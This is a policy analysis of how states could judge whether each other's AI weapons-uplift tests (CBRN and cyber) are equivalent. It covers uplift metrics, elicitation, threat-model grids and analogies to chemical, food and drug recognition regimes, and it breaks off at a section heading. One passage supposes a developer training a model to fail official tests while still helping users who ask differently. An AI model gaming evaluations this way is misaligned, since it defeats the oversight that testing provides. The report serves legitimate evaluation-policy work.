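# Judging whether two states' tests of AI weapons uplift are equivalent

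## What a weapons-uplift assessment is, and why one state might accept another's

A weapons-uplift assessment tests whether access to an AI model makes it easier for people to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Government institutes in several countries run these tests on the most capable models, often before release, and some developers run their own. Because a model usually reaches users in many countries at once, one state may want to accept another's finding without repeating the test. This is called recognition. Whether it is safe depends largely on how similar the two states' procedures are, which is hard to judge because an assessment involves many choices, and changing any one of them can change the result.

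### Uplift and its two measures

Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task. Assessors measure it against a baseline of what people can achieve without the model, for example with internet search only. A model that recites a textbook procedure gives little uplift to someone who could quickly find the textbook.

Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists conflicting uses. The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's institute ties uplift studies to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has applied the word to the change in a model's own performance between versions. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biological risks, defines uplift as the AI system's ability to do complex research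 faster and with less human expertise. These differences matter in practice because a new model may show no uplift over its predecessor even though both help a novice a great deal.

Suppose that a share p₀ of people succeed at a task without the model and a share p₁ succeed with it. Assessors can report the difference, p₁ − p₀, in percentage points, or the ratio, p₁ / p₀. The two can rank the same pair of results in opposite orders, as these invented figures show:

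| Task | Success without model | Success with model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 6% | 4 points | 3.0 |
| Easier | 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 |

The difference between the success rates with and without the model shows how many extra successes to expect. If 1,000 people attempted each task, the model would add 40 successes on the hard one and 200 on the easier one. The ratio of the two rates shows how many times more likely any one person is to succeed with the model, and by that measure the hard task is more worrying. But the ratio is undefined when nobody in the baseline group succeeds, which is likely on the hardest weapons tasks.

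Often there are no successes to count, because participants write plans and experts score them. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) had experts rate the accuracy and completeness of attack plans on eleven-point scales and then compared group averages. Ratios of such scores can mislead because, unlike differences, they depend on whether the scale starts at 0 or 1. On a scale from 0 to 10, a two-point rise from 2 to 4 doubles the score. If the same eleven points are numbered from 1 to 11, that rise is from 3 to 5, a ratio of about 1.7.

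### From threat model to finding

In a hypothetical assessment, state A's institute wants to know whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon.

Its staff begin with a threat model, a description of who might misuse the model, for which weapon, at which stage, and with what skills and resources. They choose a lone person with some college biology, a small budget and six months, at the stage of producing the agent in a makeshift laboratory. That choice leaves out trained virologists and the spreading of the agent.

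Next, the staff turn the threat model into tests. They cannot ask volunteers to grow a dangerous pathogen, so they choose a harmless organism that requires similar laboratory skills. They also write 300 questions about the problems a beginner would run into.

The staff next try to draw out the model's full ability before scoring it, a step called elicitation. The commercial version refuses many of the questions because its developer has added safeguards, meaning refusals, filters and monitoring that stop harmful use. The staff obtain a version without the safeguards, try different prompts, allow repeated attempts and connect a search tool. The model's score rises from 48 to 71 per cent. An institute with less time would have reported the lower figure for the same model.

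For the baseline, the staff recruit 120 people who fit the threat model and randomly assign them to two groups of 60. One group gets the model and the internet, and the other gets only the internet. After eight weeks, 15 people in the first group (25 per cent) and 6 in the second (10 per cent) have completed the laboratory task. The difference is 15 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5. Because the groups are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is wide, from about 2 to 28 points.

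Before the trial, the institute set a threshold, the level of measured ability or uplift at which it changes its conclusion. It would report material uplift if the difference reached 10 points and the whole confidence interval lay above zero. Both conditions hold, so the institute's finding, its official conclusion, is that the model crosses the threshold. If the threshold had been a tripling of the success rate, the same results would have produced the opposite finding. The finding does not settle what to do next. The developer may strengthen the safeguards or delay the release, or a minister may press it to do so.

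An institute's protocol is its full set of procedures, from threat model to finding. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, similarly divide studies into the actor, the scope of the attack, the baseline, the scoring and the decision rule. In their own study, the chemical and biological participants had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. The scenarios aimed at 100 or more casualties, the comparison group had a search engine, and the expert reviewers did not know which group had written each plan. By one metric the model gave expert-level instruction in all four CBRN domains, but the researchers confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. A state that used expert-level instruction as its threshold would have flagged more domains on the same evidence. The participants planned only on paper, so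 the study did not directly test whether any of them could have carried out a plan.

### Kinds of evidence

Kore and Dhawan, in *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, list automated tests, red-teaming, human uplift evaluations and agent evaluations as the usual work of an institute. The cheapest automated test is a set of questions that the model answers and software, often a second language model, grades. A good score shows knowledge, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cautions that it does not establish that anyone could complete an experiment from start to finish.

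Automated agent tasks give the model tools and let it work through many steps alone. The same review reports that AI agents have beaten the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, evading DNA-order screening and automating laboratory work. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model for dangerous help. Gupta and colleagues find this useful for proving that a danger exists, but they do not think it can show whether non-experts in general gain from the model.

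Only a human trial measures uplift as defined above, and few trials have taken place in a laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which some participants had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, while others had only the internet. The pilot was too small to give statistically significant results. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* summarises a larger randomised study, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that model parts of a virus-engineering workflow. Access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve task completion, but it modestly improved intermediate progress. This study is the best evidence of its kind, but the models it tested are now more than a year old.

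### The institutes

National institutes, which Kore and Dhawan describe as state-backed technical bodies, generally without regulatory power, do most of the governmental testing. The most prominent are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which is part of the standards agency NIST and was until recently called CAISI. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network, or NAAIMES), along with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. China is not a member. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) dates the Network to November 2024. The Network's first guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026),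 excludes human uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so the shared method does not by itself produce a finding. The institutes are also cautious about what their results can support. UK AISI considers the science too nascent for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

### Why a state would want recognition

As of early November 2026, no two states appear to have announced an agreement to recognise each other's weapons-uplift findings. The nearest step is probably the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), of 13 October. It commits the two governments to work on interoperable standards that would "enable recognition" of AI security practices, and to explore coordinated evaluations. But recognising security practices is different from recognising test findings, and coordinating a test does not oblige either side to accept the result.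 The memorandum between Britain and Australia provides for joint research and staff exchanges, according to ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. The Paris call of 9 November goes further on publication. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that non-sensitive evaluation results would go into a public directory, though a government could consult it and still repeat every test. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that neither the United States nor China has signed.

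Cost is the plainest reason to want more than this. The think tank CSIS argued in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that making companies prove safety by ten metrics in ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. Testing also burdens governments, since every human trial needs recruits, supervision and weeks of work. Budgets are uneven. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts CAISSI's annual budget at $15 million and UK AISI's at almost $90 million. Many states will never fund a full set of tests for every new model.

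More money would not end the shortage of people who can do the work. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* quotes a Microsoft statement that the necessary expertise is "uniquely held" by bodies such as the US and UK institutes and the agencies they work with. Microsoft has an interest in dealing with few testers, but other governments have also shown demand for this expertise. After UK AISI evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in April 2026, the British technology secretary told reporters that many countries were extremely interested in learning from the institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

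Repeating an assessment also spreads hazardous material. Test questions, model answers, scoring guides and transcripts can amount to instructions for the dangerous task being tested, and each new institute that handles them adds people and computers from which they might leak. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Canadian AI Safety Institute's argument for withholding CBRN and cyber datasets because of the risks of misuse and data contamination. Contamination occurs when test items enter a model's training data, so that later scores overstate its ability.

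Finally, a state may be unable to test at all. In September 2026 the White House wanted US review of new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI tested them (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* relays a Telegraph report of 11 October that Washington had dropped its request that developers withhold new models from the British before release. For those weeks even UK AISI, the better-funded institute, might have had to depend on another state's work. Most countries have no frontier developer and less bargaining power than Britain.

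### What a wrong acceptance costs

A state that accepts a foreign finding may mistakenly clear a dangerous model or block a safe one. Clearing a dangerous model gives real help to people who could not otherwise have built a weapon. This can lead to deaths, and the state may discover its error only after an attack. Blocking a safe model deprives researchers, companies and the public of a useful tool, or leaves them with unnecessary restrictions on it. This error is usually smaller and easier to reverse, but the losses become large over time if a state makes it with every new model.

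A simple calculation shows when recognition makes sense. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, m the probability that a protocol clears a dangerous model, and D the loss if that happens; let f be the probability that the protocol flags a safe model, and B the loss from blocking it. The expected loss from relying on the protocol is

q × m × D + (1 − q) × f × B.

Suppose that state A's test misses 20 per cent of dangerous models, state B's misses 10 per cent, and both have the same false alarm rate. If one model in twenty is dangerous and a miss causes a loss of 1,000 units, relying on A's test adds 0.05 × 0.10 × 1,000 = 5 units to B's expected loss. If B's own test costs 2 units, B should run it. If a miss causes a loss of only 200 units, relying on A adds just 1 unit, and B does better to accept A's finding. No government knows these quantities precisely, least of all the loss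 from a miss, but the calculation shows why two careful governments could reach different decisions about the same foreign report.

If B worries most about missing a dangerous model, it can accept A's finding that a model crosses the threshold but run its own test when A finds that a model does not. Accepting A's clearances would remove the chance for a second test to catch A's mistakes. If two tests each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only 4 per cent would get past both. Real institutes share tools and assumptions, so a second test helps less than this, but if ten states rely on one institute, a mistake it makes affects all ten.

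### Equivalent methods and competent laboratories

Before B accepts A's finding, it has to settle two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the methods are equivalent, meaning that if both institutes carried out their protocols correctly, their results or findings on the same model would agree closely enough for B's purposes. The second is whether A's laboratory is competent, meaning that its staff actually carried out the protocol properly.

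An excellent laboratory can use an unsuitable method. If A's staff run a question set faultlessly but B's law depends on what novices can do at a laboratory bench, A's test still doesn't measure what B needs to know. Two institutes can also follow the same protocol while one of them gets an unreliable result. It may tune its prompts on the questions it later uses for the final score, an error that NAAIMES counts among the most common and consequential in elicitation. Or it may unknowingly test a degraded copy of the model because the company hosting it has changed a setting.

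Judging competence and judging equivalence also take different evidence. B can judge A's competence from logs, staff qualifications, records of discarded settings and an inspection visit. To judge equivalence, B has to compare the protocols themselves and, where possible, the results they give on the same models, because even a well-run laboratory may use a threshold that means something different from B's.

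## Three standards for calling two methods equivalent

Governments already accept each other's tests and controls for chemicals, food and medicines, but on different terms. For chemicals, the laboratory must follow an agreed procedure. For food, an exporting country may use its own methods if they protect people as well as the importing country requires. For medicines, a regulator can rely on foreign trials once a smaller local study shows that the results apply to its own population.

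| | Chemicals | Food | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What countries compare | Test method and laboratory practice | Level of protection achieved | Effect of the drug in two populations |
| Evidence handed over | A study that follows the agreed guidelines | The exporter's proof, with access for inspection | The foreign trials plus, if needed, a local study |
| Who decides | Acceptance of the data is automatic; each country interprets them | The importing country | The regulator in the new region |
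| In use since | 1981 | 1995 | 1998 |

### The same procedure: chemical safety data

The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires the organisation's members, mostly wealthy countries, to accept each other's chemical safety data if the tests meet two conditions. The laboratory must use the OECD's Test Guidelines, which now include more than 160 methods for measuring such things as effects on human health and persistence in the environment. It must also follow Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), a quality system for planning, running, recording and archiving studies. Non-members can also join the scheme.

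The Test Guidelines cover the equivalence of methods, and GLP covers the competence of laboratories. According to the OECD, each guideline has enough detail for laboratories around the world to test a chemical in the same way. GLP makes one study director responsible for the whole study and requires quality assurance staff who are independent of it. Governments check compliance themselves. According to a Government of Canada document on GLP, a 1989 OECD act required members to set up authorities that inspect laboratories and audit studies, and the duty of mutual acceptance applied only to countries that had done so.

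The scheme covers only data. Each country still chooses which tests it requires and how to interpret the results, so two countries can read the same study and reach opposite decisions about a pesticide. In the hypothetical assessment above, state B would have to accept the success rates that A measured in its trial, but it could still apply its own threshold and reject A's finding. This is less than recognition, but it would spare B the cost of a trial, which is most of the expense.

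This regime has the longest record and the clearest benefit of the three. By the OECD's own 2019 estimate, it saves governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

Such a scheme would be harder to run for AI models than for chemicals because publishing a test can affect how a model performs on it. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, by accident or because the developer trains on them deliberately. A developer could also train a model to refuse or fail tasks that resemble the official test, while users could still get the same help by asking differently. Institutes could reduce both problems by publishing only the rules for writing and scoring questions and replacing the questions often, but they would then have to show that each new set was as difficult as the last.

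A shared procedure can also give every institute the same blind spot. Suppose the agreed test consists of written questions, but a new model helps mostly by looking at photographs of a failed experiment and suggesting corrections. Every institute that followed the procedure would clear the model, and repeating the test would not reveal the mistake.

The OECD has amended its guidelines almost every year, and in 2018 its Council let a technical committee make the changes directly. That is quick for an international body, but a new kind of model could make an AI protocol obsolete between annual updates. The science is also at an earlier stage. OECD countries were already applying the guidelines and GLP provisionally when they made acceptance binding in 1981. The AI institutes have no agreed procedure for human uplift trials to try out first, since the Network's first guide leaves such trials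 out.

### The same protection by different means: food safety

Article 4 of the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, bases equivalence on results. A member must accept another member's measures, even if they differ from its own, when the exporting country "objectively demonstrates" that they achieve the importing country's appropriate level of protection. The exporter must also give the importer reasonable access for inspection and testing on request, according to the text published by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO).

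The *Guidelines on the Judgement of Equivalence of Sanitary Measures* (2003) from Codex Alimentarius, the international food standards body, set out a procedure for judging equivalence. The exporting country identifies the measure it wants to replace and asks what it is for. The importing country explains the risk the measure addresses and specifies, as precisely as possible, an objective basis for comparison, such as the amount of a hazard left in the food. The exporter then submits its evidence, often a risk assessment. The importer raises any concerns, the exporter answers them, and the importer decides, giving its reasons if it refuses. Afterwards, each country must tell the other about significant changes that could affect the judgement.

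The exporter must therefore prove equivalence, the importer decides, and few requests succeed. Delev and Greaves Siew (2024), in *The Right to Refuse Equivalence of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, count only 36 decisions recognising equivalence since 1995, little more than one a year. Members had notified eleven of these to the responsible WTO committee. Nearly a tenth of the trade concerns that members raise in that committee involve equivalence.

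Legal scholars disagree about the cause. Delev and Greaves Siew quote the trade lawyer Echols, who blames rules of "unworkable complexity", but they think the problem is the structure of the obligation. An importer may refuse until the exporter has proved its case, and it must enter consultations about a wider agreement but need not conclude one. Regulators may also use different metrics or disagree about how much weight to give a piece of evidence. Codex has been consolidating its own guidance on equivalence, but according to a USDA report on the responsible committee's 2024 session, the draft would not go forward for adoption that year.

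Food law has a dispute that would almost certainly recur with AI tests, over whether a country can hold foreign controls to a higher standard than its own controls meet. In a case about Australian salmon imports, the WTO's Appellate Body separated a country's chosen level of protection from the measures it actually uses. On one reading, an importer whose controls fall short of its chosen level could refuse foreign controls that are as good as its own. Delev and Greaves Siew argue that an exporter should only have to match what the importer's own measures achieve, and guidance from the WTO committee supports them. With AI tests, B might demand that A's protocol catch 99 per cent of dangerous models when B's own catches 90 per cent. Using 90 per cent as the benchmark would be fairer, but B would first have to find out how good its own protocol is.

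This standard is attractive for weapons uplift because it would let A rely on laboratory trials and B on automated agent tasks, as long as both gave enough protection. But B must first say how much risk it accepts. The Codex guidelines allow a country to state this in words or numbers, and a phrase such as "no meaningful assistance" would leave A unsure what it has to prove.

Proof is also harder to obtain than it is for food. Inspectors can count the bacteria in a sample of meat, but an institute cannot count the attacks that a model would make possible. It also has no set of models known to be dangerous, so it cannot measure how many such models its protocol misses. A would have to argue from indirect measures, such as scores on harmless laboratory tasks, and B could dispute every step in the argument from those tasks to a real weapon.

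Incentives also differ. A country that exports beef will pay for a long submission because its farmers gain a market, but an institute that has already published its finding gains little when another state accepts it. The developer gains more because it avoids a second round of tests. The states that most need foreign findings often have the least power to demand evidence. If governments used this standard, they would probably have to make developers pay for the demonstration without letting them choose what it contains.

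### The same result after a local check: foreign drug trials

Drug regulators have a different worry, that even when a foreign trial is sound, the drug may work differently in their own country because of genetics, diet or medical practice. To address this, regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States agreed on *Ethnic Factors in the Acceptability of Foreign Clinical Data* (1998), known as E5, through ICH, a joint body for harmonising their requirements.

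E5 separates two questions. The regulator first asks whether the foreign data meet its own requirements on matters such as trial design, control groups and the outcomes measured. If they don't, the regulator can ask for more trials, which may take place in any country. It then asks whether the results apply to its own population. If it has doubts, the company may have to run a bridging study, a limited study in the regulator's region that shows whether the foreign results apply there.

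The size of the study depends on what the regulator already knows. The regulator may need no study if the drug is unlikely to act differently across populations and medical practice is similar. For a familiar class of drug, a short study of a bodily response that tracks the drug's effect may be enough. A full controlled trial will usually be necessary if the drug class is unfamiliar, the right dose is in doubt, or medical practice differs. Under E5, one successful trial should normally be enough. If the study shows a similar effect at a different dose, the regulator can often accept the foreign data and adjust the dose. If the study fails to confirm that the drug is safe and effective, the company has to produce more clinical data.

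Regulators have used E5 for more than 25 years, though unevenly. *Clinical data required for the approval of pediatric pharmaceuticals in Japan* reports that only 18.1 per cent of the children's medicines it reviewed won approval on Japanese studies alone. Many of the others relied on results from foreign children or from Japanese adults and older children. Yet Japan's regulator often requires local data alongside global cancer trials, according to *Impact of Japanese Subpopulation Data and Overall Survival in Pivotal Trials*. China still requires a bridging study with local patients for medicines already proven abroad, except for some life-threatening conditions, as *Advancing Wider Implementation of Multi-regional Clinical Trials in East Asia* explains. E5's drafters hoped that experience would reduce the need for bridging, but after 22 years of E5, *Exploring Japanese Phase I Studies in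 Global Drug Development* still urged Japan to waive more of its early local studies.

In tests of weapons uplift, A and B may use the same model but recruit different kinds of people. Novices in B may have had more laboratory teaching at school, or may speak a language in which the model performs worse. B could accept A's trial and repeat a small part of it with its own recruits. It could also follow E5's idea of using a cheaper substitute. If automated scores had predicted the results of human trials for several earlier models, B might check a similar new model with automated tests alone. That inference would be weakest for a model with new capabilities, which B would also most want to check.

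Small local trials are poor at detecting rare outcomes. According to E5, regulators generally need about 300 patients to assess a serious side effect that occurs in about one patient in a hundred. With 300 patients, there is a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. In the hard task in the first table above, 2 per cent of people succeed without the model and 6 per cent succeed with it. If B gives the model to 30 people, there is a 16 per cent chance that none of them succeeds, even though the model triples the success rate. B then can't tell whether A's result fails to carry over or B's own trial was too small. To decide how much disagreement to tolerate, B needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference between two protocols' results that it is willing to ignore.

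The other difficulty is delay. For cancer drugs, *International oncology drug approvals for multiregional or single-country clinical trials* identifies the long gap after the first country's approval as the main disadvantage of bridging in a single country. A developer may release an AI model in many countries on the same day, so an eight-week trial that starts only after A has reported will often end after people in B have started using the model. Drug companies have largely moved to multiregional trials, which recruit patients in several regions under one plan. Two institutes could likewise run one uplift trial with participants from both countries, though they would have to agree on the design before either knew the result.

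### Whether to harmonise

The OECD scheme's record is the best practical argument for making all institutes use one procedure. Once a study meets the conditions, nobody has to negotiate over its acceptance, whereas food exporters can spend years on a single request. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the OECD's AI policy site, predicts that standardised evaluations will lower companies' costs and make it easier to operate across borders, even where governments regulate differently. A common procedure also makes disagreements easier to explain. If two institutes follow the same steps and get different results, the likely causes are chance, laboratory error or different model versions. If their methods also differ, they may never identify the cause.

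Supporters of harmonisation can also point to where mutual recognition works. Delev and Greaves Siew's leading examples are the European Union and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. In both, the governments had aligned many of their rules and standards and maintained trust through institutions or regular consultations. The success of these arrangements does not show that states with very different methods would recognise each other's results.

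The best reason to allow different methods is that nobody yet knows which uplift test is right. Adopting a single procedure now would lock in today's guesses and lose the benefit of a second, different test. Delev and Greaves Siew see trust between regulators as a way to reach equivalence agreements without harmonising rules across very different legal systems. The five-step roadmap also calls for balancing standardisation with customisation, so that tests fit local languages, cultures and uses.

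Proposals for standards among AI institutes differ mainly in who would take part. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief written before the Network first met, compares three groups of countries:

- The allied governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety could move quickly and have the expertise, but other countries, especially China, might reject their standards. The brief thinks this group best suited to safety thresholds and testing methods.
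- The United States and China, perhaps with the same allies, might agree on baseline procedures that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents.
- The joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC has the widest membership, but less AI expertise, and typically revises standards only every five years.

The brief suggests that the groups could work in parallel, with the allies later submitting their standards to ISO and IEC. This order makes sense for weapons tests because the allied institutes already share some methods. But a standard that only allies write would not help a state outside the group decide whether to trust the allies' findings.

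Governments could agree first on laboratory practice, such as who signs off a trial, how long staff keep logs and who may inspect them, and leave each institute to choose its own questions and tasks. Publishing these rules carries little risk of gaming, because a developer gains little by studying them. The rules should also last longer than any test method. The OECD has amended its Test Guidelines almost every year, but it has revised its principles of Good Laboratory Practice only once, in 1997.

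## Matching the threat models

If each institute chooses its own questions and tasks, state B has to work out which threat state A had in mind before it can use A's finding. Two institutes can both report that a model gives no material uplift for biological weapons, even though one watched students write plans and the other watched trained biologists do laboratory work. The two states therefore need to describe their threat models in the same terms and see where these overlap.

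### The fields of a threat model

Six fields are enough to describe most threat models:

| Field | What it records | Biological example | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and skill | Who misuses the model and what they already know | One person with some college biology | A computer science student |
| Resources and time | Money, equipment, helpers and how long the attempt can last | A small budget and six months | $1 million of computing and three months |
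| Class of weapon or attack | What the attacker wants to make or do | A known agent, or a newly designed one | Ransomware, or an attack on a power grid |
| Stage of the pathway | Which step the model helps with | Laboratory production | Gathering information about the target |
| AI access | Safeguards on or off, tools, open weights | The public version with its safeguards | A downloaded model running with software tools |
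| Harm counted | The smallest outcome that matters | 100 or more casualties | Financial loss, or days of lost service |

A word like "amateur" describes the attacker poorly, because skill, money and time vary separately. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI systems, knowledge of the weapon's field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each has four or five tiers. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and the time tiers from less than a day to more than six months. A small extremist cell could be near the bottom for money and equipment but near the top for knowledge and time.

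Few published threat models are this specific. Zhang compared the safety policies of twelve AI developers as of April 2026. The start-up Magic described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all.

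The class of weapon matters because the same model may help with one class and not another. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) quotes a report which found that language models lower the knowledge barrier at every step for traditional biological agents. The report's forecast was that enhanced or novel agents would still require experts at most stages. A single row for "biological weapons" would merge these two threats. The stages also differ between classes. For example, Gupta and colleagues' nuclear scenario included transport and crossing a border.

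AI access is the field institutes can most easily overlook, since the model has the same name in every configuration. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that make it work, users can remove the safeguards and retrain it, and the developer can't recall it. A test with the safeguards on therefore covers only the service the developer runs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, similarly states in *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) that a safeguard test is evidence about the controls in the tested configuration and cannot show that the underlying model lacks the dangerous ability.

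### Existing attempts at a common description

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, wrote the most widely shared description of the biological pathway. It divides the creation of a biological threat into six stages: ideation, design, acquisition, build, release and amplify. The amplify stage covers using a model to increase an attack's effect on society, such as by spreading false messages. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) names three main biological threat scenarios, including the development of novel agents. To compare their tests, a Chinese and a Western institute would have to work out which of the six stages each scenario involves.

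The attacker field would need the same care. The Shanghai report describes threats by environment, threat source and capability, and sorts attackers by skill and resources under "environment". NTI lists the actor and the deployment environment separately, so matching the two descriptions by their headings would put the attacker in the wrong field.

General frameworks for AI testing often omit the attacker. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester et al., 2025) has entries for the capability, the task, the system, its inputs and the scoring, but none for who might misuse the model or at which stage. Two institutes could therefore fill in every entry identically while considering different attackers. The framework also excludes studies with human subjects. The NAAIMES guide to automated tests goes a little further. It tells evaluators to state what they have left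 out, to measure the components of an ability separately, and to use threat models when a benchmark is only indirectly related to their purpose. But it supplies no threat models for members to share.

Two projects that began in 2026 might fill this gap. NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, have convened evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States to map biological tests to published threat models. They also plan to give participants the same finding and ask what each would decide, to separate disagreements about evidence from disagreements about threats or thresholds. This is the only one of these efforts that brings Chinese and Western evaluators together, but the group works from public information and will not certify any test. In the EU, a consortium will spend three years producing CBRN risk models, scenarios and thresholds for the European Commission's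 AI Office, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). One of its subcontractors is Nemesys Insights, which worked with Amazon on Gupta and colleagues' study. Shared advisers should make the two sets of threat models easier to match, though they may also introduce the same omissions into both.

States can use common fields without agreeing on which attackers matter most. Zhang argues that common fields should expose such disagreements, because otherwise two laboratories with different starting points can appear to measure the same risk. Zhang's own taxonomy, from a master's project, covers only the attacker, so states would still have to add the weapon, the stage and the harm.

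### Mapping two threat models onto one grid

A grid has one cell for each combination of entries, such as novices at the laboratory stage with safeguards off. Two states could build one in five steps:

1. Each state fills in the six fields for every test it runs, using what the test actually involved. If volunteers had eight weeks, the entry for time is eight weeks, even if the threat model describes a six-month project.
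2. The states replace labels with facts that an outsider can check. "Novice" might become "some college biology, no degree and no laboratory job".
3. They decide how finely to divide each field. Zhang's tiers alone allow 12,500 different attackers, so the states have to merge some. They should keep two entries apart whenever either state thinks the model might help one more than the other.
4. They add every combination that worries either state, including those that nobody tests. A grid made only from existing tests would have no visible gaps.
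5. They mark each cell as covered by both states, by one or by neither, and B limits recognition to the cells that both cover.

A state with no testing programme can mark the cells it would want tested. If only A covers a cell, B can still use A's result as information, but B has no requirement of its own for A's protocol to meet. If both cover a cell, the comparison can continue, but the two institutes may still have put different effort into elicitation or used different baselines.

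Suppose state A tests novices on written plans and state B tests trained biologists on laboratory work. Both use the same class of agent and a version of the model without safeguards.

| | Planning | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | A only | Neither |
| Trained biologists | Neither | B only |

A and B share no cells, so B has no result to recognise. A reports that novices with the model wrote no better plans than novices with only the internet, perhaps because the internet already contained everything they could use. B worries that a trained biologist might use the model to find out why an experiment failed. Nobody in A's trial had that training or ran an experiment, so A's result should not make B any less worried.

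If A later tests trained biologists in the laboratory, both institutes will have covered that case, and B can consider A's result for it. Neither will have tested novices in the laboratory, so both could publish clean findings without anyone checking whether the model can guide a novice through laboratory work.

### Why total scores hide the mismatch

Suppose both institutes ask 300 questions. A asks 240 about planning and 60 about laboratory work, while B asks 60 about planning and 240 about laboratory work. A model that correctly answers 80 per cent of planning questions and 30 per cent of laboratory questions will score 70 per cent on A's test and 40 per cent on B's. Another model that correctly answers 70 per cent of both kinds will also score 70 per cent on A's test. If B sees only A's total, it can't tell these models apart, although the second is far better at the laboratory work that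 B is more worried about.

Real results vary as much between skills. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, or 22 per cent. Its success rate was 40 per cent for avoiding detection and related tasks, but about 6 per cent for exploiting software vulnerabilities. Newer models have since overtaken this one, but a total score would still hide such differences.

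Zhang points to a similar problem in finance. Six agencies rate companies on environmental, social and governance conduct, but the correlations between their ratings ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in what the agencies measured accounted for 38 per cent of the divergence. Researchers had to build a common taxonomy afterwards to compare the ratings. AI institutes could avoid this by reporting a separate score for each cell from the start.

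### When a result carries over to another cell

Success rates generalize between actors more reliably than uplift does. If trained biologists fail at a task with the model, novices with the same access, equipment and time will almost certainly fail too. If novices succeed, trained biologists probably will as well. The same applies to resources and access. A group that fails with a year and no safeguards is unlikely to succeed with a month and safeguards in place.

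These inferences depend on the quality of the test. NTI's working group accepts a low score as evidence against a capability only if the test could have detected that capability and the evaluators elicited the model's abilities adequately. Experienced biologists may also ignore the model and rely on habit. If they then fail, the result reveals little about how much the model could help someone who followed its advice.

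Uplift can rise or fall with skill. A model might raise novices' success rate from 5 to 25 per cent but trained biologists' only from 90 to 91, because they had little left to gain. Another model might leave novices at zero and raise biologists from 30 to 60 per cent, because only they can understand its suggestions. A finding of no uplift in one group therefore does not support the same conclusion about the other.

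Several organisations divide biological risk along these lines. The experts consulted by the Frontier Model Forum for a 2026 brief distinguished between lowering barriers for less skilled actors and raising the ceiling of harm for sophisticated ones. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents that can operate specialised biological models may do both, by making the tools usable for novices and letting experts test many more designs. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could handle initial interactions with such tools. They recommended targeted tests of the agents' design abilities, which success in initial interactions does not establish.

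Drawing conclusions about one stage from tests of another is harder. An attacker has to complete every stage, so a stage that remains impossible even with the model blocks the whole pathway, unless the attacker can buy, recruit or outsource a way around it. A finding of no uplift at one stage is much weaker evidence that the pathway is blocked, because people may already have been able to complete that stage without AI.

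A good score at one stage is also poor evidence about the next. Zhang describes a March 2026 study in which novices with several language models were about four times as accurate on written biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. Yet the trial of 153 novices found no significant gain in completed laboratory tasks. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so this is not a controlled comparison, but a state that had only the written study could easily have expected a large gain in the laboratory.

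### Which stages limit attackers

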